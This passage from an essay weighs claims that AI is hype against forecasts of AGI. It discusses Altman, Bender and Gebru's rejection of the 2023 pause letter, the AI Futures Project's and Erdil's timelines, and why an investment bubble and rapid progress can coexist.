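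Sam Altman has made such promises. In January 2025, he announced that OpenAI understood how to build AGI and was turning to superintelligence, and that AI agents might join the workforce that year (Dataconomy, *OpenAI sostiene che la superintelligenza è più vicina di quanto pensi*, 2025). Two weeks later, he tried to lower expectations after a rumour spread online that OpenAI had secretly built AGI (Nolan, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, 2025). A company seeking investment wants people to expect AGI soon, but it gains little if they expect it next month and don't get it. Altman's prediction about agents was premature but not baseless, since agents now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day.

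Signorelli's own remarks on AGI are brief. His 2017 book only raised the possibility, and in 2025 he wrote that the hype that might disappoint was "non solo finanziario" (not only financial). Neither is a prediction that AGI won't arrive.

### Are warnings also hype?

Signorelli does not seem to share some critics' view that warnings about dangerous AI are another kind of advertising. In his podcast episode on Nick Land, the prophet of AI's triumph, he says that what Land prophesied is now happening and asks what people can do to stop the rest of it from coming true.

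Bender is one of the critics who do hold this view. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that cited the stochastic parrots paper in support and asked AI labs to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected the letter in a public statement. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic images and text. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and turned attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They argued that the harm comes from people and companies that deploy AI now, and they wanted laws on transparency, accountability and exploitative working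 conditions.

Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's narrative benefited the institute's supporters. She had some reason to be suspicious of Elon Musk, who signed the letter, because the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute and he was setting up his own AI company that spring. It is much harder to see how a pause would have benefited OpenAI, which was ahead at the time. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning* describes a second statement, from May 2023, in which more than 350 people warned of a risk of extinction. Altman signed it, and so did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger.

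The 2023 statement's section on companies' responsibility still holds up, but the part about imaginary minds does not. The letter's phrase "human-competitive intelligence" is now something of an understatement for a system that can settle the Unique Games Conjecture.

Bender developed the argument with the sociologist Alex Hanna in a book whose Italian edition is called *L'inganno dell'intelligenza artificiale* ("The deception of artificial intelligence"). Librobreve's review, *L'inganno dell'intelligenza artificiale di Emily M. Bender e Alex Hanna (Fazi)*, explains that the book's target is the ideological story that presents AI as destiny, more than the technology itself. That story makes money and helps companies justify collecting data, exploiting hidden human labour and concentrating power. This is very close to the thesis of *Simulacri digitali*. The reviewer liked the book but thought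 its firm stance sometimes led it to neglect grey areas and AI's real uses. Bender and Hanna also rely on the claim that these systems produce text without understanding it. Signorelli's argument about money doesn't need that claim, which has become harder to defend.

### What a speaker's interest proves

If Altman would announce that AGI is near whether or not it was, his announcement is not evidence either way. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 should still think so after hearing it. A critic who lowers that estimate to 10% because OpenAI needs investors is also making a mistake, because that need has no bearing on what the next model will be able to do. The same reasoning applies to Burry, who makes money if AI shares fall, and to writers who sell books about hype.

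It helps to consider claims from people who don't sell AI, such as Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Legge Zero's *Pillola rossa o pillola blu?* quotes her as saying that the Commission had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it the following year. She may only have been repeating what company heads had told her, though.

Daniel Kokotajlo is a better example. He left OpenAI in 2024 and was ready to give up his shares rather than sign a promise not to criticise the company. In *Artificial intelligence will surpass human intelligence by 2027*, Ricciolini describes the scenario that Kokotajlo and four other researchers then wrote. Their group, the AI Futures Project, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the update's forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers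 will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a lot. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Before the update, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave only even odds that AI could replace the best AI researchers by the start of 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one lab, which is a narrow base for such a large claim.

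Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. In such an explosion, AI would improve AI research, producing better AI that improves it faster still, until AI surpassed every human expert. Erdil thinks full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after. In 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, so a shorter forecast would better serve his financial interest.

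The two forecasts concern somewhat different events, but they do disagree, and by a lot. Still, Erdil gives a 20% chance of something enormous happening within about two years, and Marcus's view that LLMs will probably never deliver the promised revolution is far from both forecasts.

### Why a bubble and rapid progress can go together

In May 2026 the Italian internet entrepreneur Stefano Quintarelli wrote on the Nexa mailing list that AI was a bubble but not useless (recorded in Beppe, *Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, 2026). Both can be true, because a bubble means that people have paid too much for something, and they can overpay for a thing that works. Invezz gives the example of railways, which changed the world while railway shares lost 70% of their value.

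Investors can create a bubble just by expecting AGI too soon. Banca del Fucino's *Flash IA Bolla o non Bolla* (2025) treats it as certain that AI will transform work to some extent, and asks whether it will do so soon enough to justify share prices. An investor who could earn 10% a year elsewhere should pay about $91 today for $100 of profit that arrives in one year, but only about $26 if it arrives in fourteen years. So if shareholders pay for AGI profits they expect in 2027 but that arrive in 2040, they will have paid more than three times what those profits were worth, even though they were right that AGI would come. Companies that borrowed money might not last until then, because they must repay bondholders on a fixed date.

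The Signal points out, as reassurance, that railways, electricity and the internet all left enormous value behind when their bubbles burst. AI would leave less useful equipment, because the chips in a data centre are out of date within a few years, whereas a railway line is useful for decades. The trained models would survive a crash, however, and anyone could keep using those already released for download.
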